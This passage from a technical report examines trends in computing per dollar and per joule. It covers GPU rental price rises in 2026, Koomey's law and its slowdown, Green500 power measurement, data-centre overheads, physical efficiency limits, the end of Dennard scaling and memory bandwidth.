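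DDR5 is separate from the HBM on the chip, but HBM is scarce too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM supply in 2025, measured by value.

If a memory shortage raised HBM prices, the effect on buyers would depend mostly on how Nvidia priced its chips. If HBM doubled in price, a B200 would cost $9,300 to make instead of $6,400. If Nvidia added only the extra $2,900 to a price of $32,000, computing per dollar would fall 8%. If it kept its margin at 80%, the price would rise to $46,500 and computing per dollar would fall 31%.

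### Better chips, less computing per dollar

Computing per dollar can fall even as chips improve, as it did for people renting GPUs in 2026. Nebius raised its on-demand rents on 1 October, its second increase in three months. The table combines the old and new rents, from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, with each chip's peak FP8 speed.

| Chip | Rent per hour in September | Rent per hour from 1 October | FP8 operations per dollar in September | FP8 operations per dollar from 1 October |
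|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 1.85 × 10¹⁸ | 1.58 × 10¹⁸ |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 1.58 × 10¹⁸ | 1.32 × 10¹⁸ |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 2.06 × 10¹⁸ | 1.71 × 10¹⁸ |

A customer who rented H100s, a 2022 design, in September and switched to B300s, a 2025 design, in October got 8% fewer FP8 operations per dollar. The B300 still gave 8% more per dollar than an H100 rented on the same day. A customer whose model works well in FP4 gained a lot from the switch, because the B300 is so much faster in that format that it gave almost three times as many operations per dollar as the September H100 did in FP8.

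The H200 provides fewer FLOP/s per dollar than the H100 in both months, because it costs more and has the same peak speed. Customers pay extra for its larger, faster memory, which FLOP/s per dollar doesn't measure.

It is less clear whether purchase prices followed rents, since Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and the two can move separately. If Nvidia had held its prices steady through 2026, computing per dollar would have risen as usual for chip buyers but fallen for renters, and the cloud providers would have kept the difference.

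## Computing per joule

Computing per joule follows the hardware more closely than computing per dollar does, because it does not depend on sellers' margins or a shortage of chips to rent. An H100 used as much electricity per calculation after Nebius raised its rental prices in October as before. Computing per joule still depends on whether the machine is busy, and on whether the power figure covers one chip, a whole computer or the building around it. Published doubling times for computing per joule range from 1.2 to 2.6 years. At its pace since 2023, the Green500's record would take about 18 years to double.

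### Koomey's law

Under Koomey's law, the number of computations that a computer does per kilowatt-hour at peak output doubles about every 1.57 years. The law takes its name from Jonathan Koomey, then at Stanford University. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, followed the trend from ENIAC, the vacuum-tube machine that the US War Department announced in February 1946. Their data ran to 2009. Peak output means that the machine is working as fast as it can, so the quantity is

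computations per kilowatt-hour = computations in an hour at full speed / kilowatt-hours used in that hour

ENIAC did a few hundred calculations a second and consumed 150 kilowatts, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011). If "a few hundred" means 300, ENIAC used 500 joules per calculation, roughly the energy needed to lift a 50-kilogram person one metre. If calculations per joule doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, they doubled about 40 times, which is roughly a trillionfold improvement.

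Published figures for the doubling time are 1.5, 1.57 and 1.6 years. They differ partly because of rounding and partly because they cover different periods. Slides by Koomey (2010) give 1.6 years for the whole record, while those by Koomey (2011) also give 1.5 years for the personal-computer era from 1976 to 2009. Over 63 years, a doubling time of 1.5 years gives six times as much improvement as one of 1.6.

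*Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, an earlier version of the study, by Koomey, Berard and colleagues, attributes the trend mainly to smaller transistors, which switch faster and use less power. This explains why speed and efficiency rose at similar rates, but not the trend before transistors. Koomey told MIT Technology Review that the pattern applies to any technology that switches with electrons. Engineers made vacuum-tube machines faster by making parts smaller and shortening the time signals took to travel between them, which also saved energy.

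The unit of the series is a weak point, because a "computation" is not a FLOP and computers did very different work in 1946 and 2009. AI Impacts relied on the result in *Electrical efficiency of computing* but noted that it did not know how the researchers had measured a computation.

### The slowdown after 2000

Koomey later reanalyzed the data from the 2011 study and found that peak efficiency had doubled only every 2.6 years since 2000 (*Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*). The 2011 study had not looked at those years separately, so Koomey's law was already about a decade out of date when it became famous. An earlier version of the study had expected the old trend to last at least another five to ten years.

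One slow decade has little effect on a trend fitted over six decades. If efficiency doubled every 2.6 years from 2000 to 2009, it doubled about 3.5 times in that period, and the other 36.6 doublings took place in the preceding 54 years. That is one doubling every 1.5 years, which matches the rate AI Impacts gives for 1945 to 2000.

The chip maker AMD then offered Koomey data for 2008 to 2016, and the trend in peak efficiency in those data lay almost exactly on his line. AMD is unlikely to have invented this evidence, even though it sells the chips and its engineer Sam Naffziger was Koomey's co-author, because the data showed its products improving more slowly.

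Koomey attributes the slowdown in efficiency gains to the end of Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors could run at lower voltages. Chipmakers responded by putting several processor cores on each chip, but they could not keep up the old rates of improvement, according to DNV's *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*. DNV calculates that doubling every year and a half gives a hundredfold gain over a decade, while doubling every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain.

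### Idle laptops and busy data centres

Most computers spend very little time at peak output, often as little as 1%, according to Greentech Media's *Improving the Energy Efficiency of Computing as Moore's Law Slows*. Koomey and Naffziger therefore proposed a second measure, typical-use efficiency, in the magazine *Electronic Design*. It counts the energy a computer uses over a normal period, including time spent idle, on standby or asleep.

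Suppose a laptop draws 30 watts at full speed for 1% of the time and 3 watts while idling for the other 99%. Its average draw is 3.27 watts, of which idling accounts for 2.97. Doubling its peak efficiency, so that it does the same work on 15 watts, would cut the average by less than 5%, while halving its idle power would cut it by 45%.

The opposite is true of a machine that is rarely idle. A server that draws 1,000 watts for 90% of the time and 200 watts otherwise averages 920 watts. Doubling its peak efficiency saves 49% of its energy, while halving its idle power saves 1%. Laptop makers therefore have a strong reason to reduce idle power, while the owner of an AI training cluster cares almost entirely about peak efficiency. Ordinary data centres fall in between. In 2011 Koomey called most of their computers "terribly underutilized", so they too had much to gain from using less power while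 idle.

Typical-use efficiency kept rising quickly after peak efficiency slowed. According to WordDisk, an online encyclopaedia, AMD reported in 2020 that its mobile processors had become 31.7 times as efficient since 2014. That is a doubling every 1.2 years, faster than the rate in Koomey's original law. Koomey reviewed the data and confirmed that AMD had beaten its goal of a 25-fold gain.

However, gains from cutting idle power are limited. If the laptop above used no power when idle, its average draw would fall from 3.27 watts to 0.30, an 11-fold improvement that its makers could not repeat. Koomey expected the rapid gains to last "at least the next few years" after 2016.

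### Supercomputers since 2008

Supercomputers run near full load, so peak efficiency is the relevant measure for them. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* (Prieto et al., 2024) found that the maximum energy efficiency of high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, while their performance doubled every 1.85 years.

At these two rates, efficiency grew about 94-fold over those 15 years and performance about 276-fold. Under Koomey's original law, efficiency would have grown about 750-fold. Performance can outgrow efficiency only if machines draw more power, so the two rates imply that power use roughly tripled, rising about 7.5% a year. This is only a rough guide to any real machine, because the most efficient computers are usually not the fastest ones.

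The performance figure also depends on the period. In *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, Koomey reports that the speed of the most powerful supercomputers doubled only every 2.3 years over a decade that ended before Frontier, while Prieto and colleagues' period includes it.

### How the Green500 measures power

The Green500 began in the late 2000s and joined the TOP500's website in 2013. Its rules define three levels of measurement quality, which differ in how much of the machine the owner meters, which subsystems the measurement includes, and how often and how accurately the instruments take readings.

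Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, describe how they qualified Kuma, a cluster at the Swiss university EPFL, using 80 computers with four H100s each. For Level 2, in 2024, they read the power units in each rack every second, covering the network and storage as well as the computers. Level 3 requires energy measurements of the entire system, sampled 5,000 times a second, so in 2025 they installed separate meters on the electrical rails above the racks. They measured 291.9 kilowatts at full speed, up from 274.4 the year before, partly because the rails also supplied cooling fans and some extra networking equipment.

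The team also limited how much power each GPU could draw. The Level 2 results were:

| Limit per GPU, watts | HPL speed, petaFLOP/s | Cluster power, kilowatts | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 11.95 | 274.4 | 43.6 |
| 500 | 11.66 | 212.2 | 55.0 |
| 350 | 8.85 | 167.0 | 53.0 |

A chip needs a higher voltage to run faster, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage, so a chip uses the most energy per calculation near its top speed. Efficiency also falls at very low power limits, probably because the processors, network and storage keep drawing power while the calculation takes longer.

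The test understates how much speed is lost at the 500-watt limit. It showed almost no loss, but some GPUs had defective thermal pads and overheated, which probably slowed the 700-watt run. After repairs, the best limit was 450 watts, which raised efficiency by 26% and reduced speed by 11%.

EPFL submitted Kuma's 700-watt run to the TOP500, which ranks machines by speed, and its 500-watt run to the Green500, which ranks them by efficiency. Kuma's efficiency therefore differs between the two lists, and the gap equals about nine months of progress at the rate Prieto and colleagues found.

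### Why small machines lead

The Green500's top ten machines were the same in November 2026 as in June. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, leads with 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt, but it ranked only 446th on the TOP500 in June. The table compares the Green500 figures for several machines with the efficiency implied by the HPL speed and power on the list.

| Machine | HPL speed, petaFLOP/s | Power, megawatts | Speed divided by power, billion FLOP/s per watt | Green500 figure |
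|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 3.05 | 0.046 | 66 | 73.3 |
| ROMEO-2025 | 9.86 | 0.160 | 62 | 70.9 |
| Capella | 24.06 | 0.445 | 54 | 68.1 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 29.69 | 61 | 60.9 |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 42.22 | 52 | 52.1 |

The last two columns agree for the two largest machines but not for the small ones, whose owners most likely submitted separate runs tuned for efficiency, as EPFL did. KAIROS leads El Capitan by 20% on the Green500 figures but by only about 9% on speed divided by power. Capella, in Dresden, is ahead of El Capitan on the Green500 figures but behind it on speed divided by power.

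According to TOP500 (2026), small machines lead because efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems built from identical technology get larger. A larger machine needs more networking, and its processors spend more time waiting for one another. KAIROS, ROMEO-2025 and the third-placed Levante extension in Hamburg share the same design. KAIROS is the smallest and most efficient of the three, which fits this explanation, but Levante is slightly less efficient than ROMEO-2025 despite being smaller, so size isn't the only influence.

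Germany's JUPITER is a better test because its main components match those of KAIROS. Tom's Hardware reports that it reaches one exaFLOP/s at 15.79 megawatts, or 63 billion FLOP/s per watt. JUPITER is more than 300 times as fast as KAIROS but only about 4% less efficient when efficiency is calculated for both as speed divided by power. KAIROS's lead is due more to tuning than to size.

Different machines hold the Green500 and TOP500 records because adding hardware and power can raise a machine's TOP500 rank without improving its efficiency. Multiplying KAIROS's efficiency by LineShine's power would give 3.1 exaFLOP/s, 41% more than the fastest listed machine has reached.

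Accelerators don't guarantee high efficiency. Aurora has GPUs and gets only 26 billion FLOP/s per watt, half as much as LineShine, which has none. LineShine's efficiency gain over Fugaku, the previous CPU-only leader at about 15 billion, works out to a doubling every 3.3 years, slower than the trend for the most efficient machines.

### The record since 2013

In Benhari and colleagues' data, the best efficiency on the Green500 rose from 4.5 billion FLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 billion in 2023, doubling every 2.6 years. Koomey found the same rate for ordinary computers after 2000. For a few years after 2019, the list seemed to catch up with Koomey's law as GPU machines took the top places, but then progress stalled.

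From 2023 to November 2026 the record rose only 12%, or about 4% a year. At the pace Prieto and colleagues found, it would have reached about 160 instead of 73. The slowdown is probably weak evidence about AI hardware, because the Green500 counts only FP64 operations, and Nvidia's FP64 speed has fallen since the H100 generation that KAIROS uses. The shortage of new machines on the list has probably also slowed the record's growth.

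| Computers measured | Period | Doubling time | Gain over ten years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, peak output | 1946–2009 | 1.57 years | ×83 | Koomey and colleagues |
| All types, peak output | after 2000 | 2.6 years | ×14 | Koomey |
| AMD mobile processors | 2014–2020 | 1.2 years | ×320 | WordDisk |
| Most efficient high-performance computers | 2008–2023 | 2.29 years | ×21 | Prieto and colleagues |
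| Green500 leader | 2013–2023 | 2.6 years | ×15 | Calculated from Benhari and colleagues |
| Green500 leader | 2023–2026 | 18 years | ×1.5 | Calculated from Benhari and colleagues and TOP500 |

The fourth and fifth rows describe nearly the same machines. Their figures differ because they cover different years, and because one comes from a fitted trend and the other from comparing two endpoints. Richart and colleagues cite a third figure, a doubling every two years since 2013, which the list's records don't support.

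### From the chip to the building

The efficiency on a chip's specification sheet is its peak speed divided by its rated power, the most it should draw in sustained use. A working computer also needs CPUs, memory, networking and storage, and the building needs cooling and equipment that converts the power supply to the right voltage. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures the building's share:

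PUE = power entering the data centre / power reaching the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and power conversion used nothing. Richart and colleagues put EPFL's at about 1.3, so for every kilowatt-hour the computers use, the building uses another 0.3. The same HPL run on Kuma has three efficiencies, depending on where the accounting stops:

| Power counted | Kilowatts | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
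|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the 320 GPUs | 224 | 55 |
| Whole cluster, as measured | 292 | 42 |
| Whole cluster and its share of the building | 379 | 32 |

A forecaster who multiplied the first figure by a site's power would overestimate the site's computing by 70%. The Green500 uses the second figure. Pilz and colleagues use the third kind, dividing an AI supercomputer's FP16 speed by all the power the data centre needs.

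Companies have already made most of the possible energy savings in data-centre buildings. Scientific American reports overheads of about 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of computing at Google, against 0.8 or 0.9 in typical in-house data centres. Moving work from a building with an overhead of 0.85 to one with 0.15 cuts total energy use by 38%. After that, even perfect cooling and power conversion could raise efficiency by only another 15%. The efficiency of leading AI supercomputers rises that much in about six months, at a rate of 1.34-fold a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

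AI sites may have somewhat more overhead left to cut. Epoch AI estimates their overhead at 20–50%, while Pilz and colleagues treat PUE as already close to 1.0. The two may be describing different things, because a site's cooling plant has to handle the hottest afternoon of the year, whereas PUE is usually an annual average. Even eliminating a 50% overhead would give only a 1.5-fold gain, equal to less than a year and a half of progress in chips.

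PUE can also improve without saving energy. A fan inside a server counts as computing equipment, while the same fan in the wall counts as overhead, so moving cooling into the server lowers the PUE even if total energy use stays the same.

### Rated power and power drawn

Rated power is a maximum, and the power a machine actually draws depends on what it is running. HPL keeps Kuma close to its maximum, which Richart and colleagues warn makes the benchmark unrepresentative of normal use. A machine draws less power when a program waits for data or stops to save its progress.

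Pilz and colleagues calculate efficiency as peak speed divided by peak power, but note that efficiency in practice would be achieved speed divided by average power. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, and dividing its peak speed by that power gives 670 billion FLOP per joule. When they estimate how large a machine a training run needs, Pilz and colleagues assume that the machine achieves 40% of its peak speed. If Colossus drew 80% of its maximum power at that speed, it would do 330 billion FLOP per joule, about half the peak figure.

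Peak power determines how large a site the grid can support, because the power company has to be able to supply the peak. The electricity bill depends on average power. If programs use the chips more fully, achieved efficiency can rise without any change in hardware, and none of the series in this section would show it.

### Physical limits

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could become 100 billion times as efficient before reaching a limit, leaving aside new technologies such as quantum computing. MIT Technology Review reported that they had improved about 40,000-fold by 2011, which left room for a further 2.5-million-fold improvement. Koomey told the magazine that progress was "only limited by our cleverness, not the physics". Computers would have reached Feynman's limit around 2045 at Koomey's original rate, but would take until the mid-2060s if efficiency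 doubled every 2.6 years.

A more basic limit comes from thermodynamics. Most logic circuits destroy information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one, and if the result is 0 nobody can tell which of three possible inputs produced it. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. KAIROS uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per FP64 operation, enough in principle to erase almost five billion bits.

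Converting the Landauer bound into a limit on FLOP per joule requires an assumption about how many bits an operation erases. With 1,000 erasures per FP64 operation, the limit is 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, 4.7 million times KAIROS's efficiency. Reaching it would take 22 doublings, or about 58 years at 2.6 years per doubling, which puts the date in the 2080s. Assuming ten times as many erasures brings the date forward by less than nine years, so the estimate depends much less on that guess than on the assumption that the trend continues.

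The bound applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the bound, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Ordinary chips will probably stop becoming more efficient long before they reach the Landauer bound. They use CMOS, the standard transistor technology, which uses energy to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and loses some as current leaking through transistors that are off. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated the minimum energy for each in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. One FP4 operation at that limit would use about 74,000 times the Landauer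 minimum for erasing one bit.

A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. Counting from 2023, chips would reach the limit around 2041 if efficiency doubled every 2.29 years, and around 2043 if it doubled every 2.6 years. The estimate of the limit combines several uncertain quantities, and chips would reach a limit ten times lower around 2033 at the faster rate. Growth of 1.34-fold a year from 2023 to 2030 would fit under either limit, since it amounts to less than an eightfold gain. Continuing at that rate to 2040 would require a gain of about 145-fold, most of the 200-fold gain available under the central estimate.

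## Why the trends grow at different rates and break at different times

Ordinary chips are still about 200 times less efficient than the estimated limit for their technology, so the slowdowns so far must have had other causes. The three measures respond to those causes differently, as some simplified arithmetic shows:

frontier performance = speed per chip × number of chips

price-performance = speed per chip / price per chip

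energy efficiency = speed per chip / power per chip

Faster chips raise all three measures, but buying more chips raises only frontier performance. Higher chip prices lower price-performance without affecting energy efficiency, while higher power per chip lowers energy efficiency without affecting price-performance.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, smaller transistors made chips faster, cheaper and more efficient at the same time. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why they could do so without overheating. A transistor uses power mostly by charging and discharging a tiny capacitance as it switches:

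power per transistor = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance, *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed, the number of cycles per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and lower the voltage by the same factor. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, *V*² halves, and the smaller transistors can switch 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power. There are twice as many of them, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat as before.

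The table shows what one such generation does if the voltage falls and if it doesn't.

| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock speed rises | Voltage fixed, clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Energy per switch | ×0.35 | ×0.71 | ×0.71 |
| Clock speed | ×1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1 |
| Heat per mm² | ×1 | ×2 | ×1.4 |

Leakage limited how far engineers could lower the supply voltage. A transistor should stay off below its threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage calls for a lower threshold. The current leaking through a switched-off transistor grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt by the mid-2000s and have changed little since.

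Raising clock speeds at a fixed voltage would have doubled the heat per square millimetre with each generation. The clock speeds of Intel's desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, about 39% a year. Intel then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version. Twenty years later its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, a gain of under 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found the same plateau in AI chips, with no significant change in the clock speeds of accelerators released between 2010 and 2023.

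Growth in energy efficiency slowed around 2000, several years before growth in clock speed did, probably because voltages were already falling more slowly than transistors were shrinking. Energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, so efficiency gains slowed immediately, while clock speeds could keep rising until chips became too hot to cool. The power of a desktop processor rose from a few watts in 1990 to about 115 in 2004, which would not have happened under perfect Dennard scaling.

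The table implies that energy per switch improves by 1.5 doublings per generation when voltage falls. With a new generation every two to two and a half years, efficiency would double every 1.3 to 1.7 years, which matches Koomey's original figure of 1.57. When voltage is fixed, each generation brings only half a doubling, so efficiency would double every four to five years. Koomey measured 2.6 years after 2000, which suggests that designers made up much of the loss in other ways, such as using several slower cores instead of one fast one.

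GPUs later came close to the old pace in the number formats AI uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of each year's top Nvidia GPU grew almost as fast as the speed of Intel's desktop processors had in the late 1990s. But the newer gains came with higher prices and power use. Nvidia's B300 draws two to three times as much power as the leading server and workstation CPUs of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

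### What a transistor costs

Shrinking transistors also used to improve price-performance, because each new generation made them cheaper. It is hard to tell whether this is still true, since the factories that make chips to order don't publish their prices. In 2020 Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated what a chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost in each generation made by TSMC, the largest of these manufacturers. The cost fell about 21% a year between the 90-nanometre generation of 2004 and the 28-nanometre generation of 2011, and about 9% a year from then until the 7-nanometre generation of 2018. It then rose slightly, from $233 to $238, at 5 nanometres. The 5-nanometre estimate dates from the start of production, when prices are usually highest, so it is weak evidence that the decline has ended, but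 there is stronger evidence that it has slowed.

Larger chips also cost more because they contain more defects, so Nvidia builds spare cores into each chip. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the silicon of the H100 generation has 18,432 ordinary FP32 cores, but the GPUs on sale use 16,896 or 14,592, leaving between 8% and 21% unused. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once. Since 2024, Nvidia has joined two pieces of silicon into one GPU to fit more transistors than a single exposure can make.

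The cost of transistors now has little effect on the price of AI chips. The silicon that does the arithmetic accounts for less than 15% of the $6,400 that a B200 costs to make, and for less than 3% of its price of about $32,000 if Nvidia's margin is 80%. Halving the cost of that silicon would save Nvidia less than $480 per chip. Slower progress in transistor costs could therefore plausibly have slowed price-performance gains for ordinary processors, which sell at thinner margins, but it is a poor explanation for what happened to GPU prices after 2022.

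### Specialised matrix units

Transistor counts explain only part of the growth in GPU speed. Among the machine-learning chips in Epoch AI's dataset, transistor counts doubled every 2.9 years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, even without counting Tensor Cores. Matrix units such as Tensor Cores, combined with shorter number formats, brought much larger gains. On average, chips ran about 8 times as fast in FP16 on their matrix units as in FP32 on their ordinary cores, and the H100 ran about 15 times as fast.

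Matrix units raise all three measures because they increase speed much more than price or power. At its rated 700 watts, the H100 does about 1.4 trillion FP16 operations per joule on its Tensor Cores but only about 0.09 trillion FP32 operations per joule on its ordinary cores. An efficiency series that counted only ordinary FP32 speed would rank the H100 far below Nvidia's L40, a lesser chip that does 0.30 trillion per joule.

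Adding such units gives a one-time gain. Designers can enlarge them, as Nvidia has, but only by using more silicon or taking space from other circuits. The TOP500 and Green500 benefited less because they count FP64 operations, and the FP64 circuits on Nvidia's newest chips have lost space to the matrix units. Accelerators still helped both lists. Benhari and colleagues found that the most efficient machines with accelerators were about ten times as efficient as the most efficient machines without them, and that the gap was growing.

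### The memory bandwidth gap

Chipmakers can shrink a chip's arithmetic circuits, but the chip still has to fetch data through wires to separate memory chips, and the number and speed of those wires have grown more slowly. In Epoch AI's data, memory capacity and bandwidth each doubled about every four years. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, bandwidth grew 22.6% a year.

That growth depended partly on a change of technology. In 2016 Nvidia began using HBM, which has stacked memory chips and a much wider connection to the processor. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, bandwidth on the best data-centre GPU rose from 333 to 732 billion bytes per second that year. HBM's bandwidth has since grown 26.8% a year, while the bandwidth of graphics memory, the older technology, has grown about half as fast over the whole period.

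The gap is easiest to see as the number of operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one number:

- Nvidia's C870 of 2007 did 346 billion FP32 operations a second and could read 19 billion FP32 numbers, so it had time for 18 operations per number.
- Nvidia's best chips of 2024 and 2025 do 2,250 trillion FP16 operations a second and can read about 3.9 trillion FP16 numbers, so they have time for about 580.

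Programs that seldom reuse their data, like the ones HPCG imitates, gain almost nothing from the extra arithmetic. This is one reason machine-learning training typically reaches 20–70% of peak speed while common supercomputing programs reach only 5–20%, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Slow memory doesn't lower peak FLOP/s, so it doesn't reduce price-performance or energy efficiency figures calculated from specification sheets. Memory does affect price, because HBM accounts for about 45% of the B200's production cost. Its supply can also limit how many chips are made. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified HBM and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processor, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, while supplies of the arithmetic silicon were sufficient.

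### Budgets

Higher spending can make the fastest machines faster without any technical progress. Pilz and colleagues estimated that spending on hardware for the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year. If chips had stopped improving in 2019 and kept the same price, that growth in spending alone would have doubled the largest machine's speed every 13 months. The top speed on the TOP500 list has doubled only about every 26 months since 2013, even with better chips.

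Companies have kept spending more on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that its spending is growing about 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. Only part of this money goes into larger single machines, since companies spread their computing over many sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year.

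A larger budget doesn't directly change computing per dollar or per joule. It can do so indirectly when many buyers want the same chips, as in 2023, when demand jumped and Nvidia had little reason to cut the price of the H100.

### When each trend broke

The table gives dates for the main changes and distinguishes between causes that follow from direct measurements or well-understood physics and causes that researchers have inferred. Two of the changes, the arrival of matrix units in 2016–2017 and the jump in price-performance from late 2024, were speed-ups.

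| Date | Measure | Size of the change | Likely cause | Standing of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | Energy efficiency at peak output | Doubling time rose from about 1.5 to 2.6 years | Voltages fell more slowly than transistor size | Mechanism established, its share of the slowdown inferred |
| About 2005 | Clock speed | Growth fell from about 39% a year to under 3% | Heat, once voltages stopped falling | Established |
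| About 2008 | Speed of the 500th machine on the TOP500 | Growth fell from ×1.91 to ×1.55 a year | Owners added processors more slowly | Established for machines without accelerators, owners' reasons inferred |
| About 2013 | Speed of the TOP500 leader | Growth fell from 94% to 38% a year | Slower FP64 progress, public budgets and site power | Inferred |
| 2016–2017 | FP16 speed of Nvidia GPUs | One-time gain of roughly tenfold | FP16 circuits and Tensor Cores | Established |
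| 2023–2024 | Price-performance of AI chips sold | 6% a year until mid-2024, then about a doubling in the year from late 2024 | Buyers stayed with the H100, then moved to Blackwell | Established from estimated sales, Nvidia's pricing motives inferred |
| 2026 | New machines on the TOP500 | 27 in November, against 45 a year earlier and about 190 per list before 2012 | AI companies buying scarce hardware | Inferred |

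Researchers disagree about the cause of the 2008 break. According to Benhari and colleagues, Milojicic and others attribute it to the end of Dennard scaling, while Strohmaier and colleagues attribute it to slower growth in the number of processors. The speed of each processor chip grew just as fast after 2008 as before in Strohmaier's figures, which rules out the simplest version of the Dennard explanation. The end of Dennard scaling could still be the underlying cause. If each new chip needed at least as much power as its predecessor, an owner with a fixed power supply could no longer keep adding chips. Because public machines take a long time to plan, this would also explain why the list slowed about three years after clock speeds stalled, but nobody has tested this explanation.

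The 2013 break is harder to explain. The fastest machines of the preceding years had gained speed by adopting accelerators, and this one-time gain may have hidden an earlier slowdown and made the break appear late.

Turnover on the list has clearly fallen, though the cause is unclear. Between 1993 and 2023, according to Benhari and colleagues, a machine stayed on the list for 1.4 years on average, and 80% of machines left within two years. At the pace of November 2026, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years.

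### Does computing per dollar or per watt grow faster?

Two studies of GPUs reached opposite conclusions about whether speed per dollar or speed per watt grew faster. In Epoch AI's 2023 analysis, the FP32 speed per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years and their speed per watt every 3.0 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per watt grew faster in every number format. The table adds other estimates. Its per-watt figures for Nvidia's GPUs come from growth in their speed and rated power, and its per-dollar figure for supercomputers comes from growth in their speed and cost.

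| Hardware | Doubling time per dollar, years | Doubling time per watt, years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning chips, FP32, 2010–2023 | 2.1 | 3.0 | Epoch AI, 2023 |
| GPUs of all kinds, FP32, 2006–2021 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Epoch AI, 2023 |
| Leading machine-learning chips | 2.6 | 2.0 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP32, 2007–2025 | 2.5 | 1.9 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, FP16, 2007–2025 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
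| Leading AI supercomputers, FP16, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.4 | Pilz and colleagues |

Speed per dollar divided by speed per watt is watts per dollar, so which measure grows faster depends only on whether a chip's price or its power is rising faster. Launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 14.8% a year and their rated power rose 4.6%, so speed per watt grew faster than speed per dollar. Epoch AI's 2023 rates imply a similar rise in power, about 7% a year, but a fall in prices of about 3% a year.

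Matrix units are very unlikely to be why the two studies disagree about whether speed per dollar or speed per watt grew faster. Epoch AI left Tensor Cores out of its FP32 figures and Del Sozzo and colleagues counted them, which explains much of the difference between the studies' growth rates. But counting them raises both measures by the same factor, so it can't change which grew faster as long as both measures cover the same chips. Epoch AI had prices for 33 chips and power ratings for 43, so the effects don't cancel exactly.

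Chip selection is the most likely cause. Epoch AI's 47 machine-learning chips include gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, on which researchers also train models. Gaming cards are much cheaper than data-centre GPUs, so the average price in a dataset that mixes the two can stay flat even while data-centre prices rise sharply. In Baily and colleagues' mixed dataset, for example, average prices fell 1% a year. The laboratories' move to better chips may also have made the per-dollar trend steeper. Epoch AI's 2022 analysis cites a study of more than 4,000 GPU models in which speed per watt doubled every three to four years, more slowly than Epoch AI's own estimate for speed per dollar.

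**Price data** are poor in both studies. Del Sozzo and colleagues had prices for 68 of their 102 GPUs and didn't adjust them for inflation, which averaged about 2.5% a year. Adjusting would reduce price growth from 14.8% to about 12% a year, still well above the growth in power. Over 18 years, the gap between the two rates amounts to a fivefold rise in dollars per watt. Price errors could reverse the order only if they overstated the prices of recent chips fivefold relative to older ones, and estimates of the H100's price differ by less than a factor of two. Epoch AI adjusted for inflation and, for hardware available only to rent, estimated prices from Google's cloud prices in July 2023. If rents on old chips had fallen by then, those chips would look like better value than they were at launch, which would slow the measured growth per dollar. Falling rents therefore can't explain the fast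 growth Epoch AI found.

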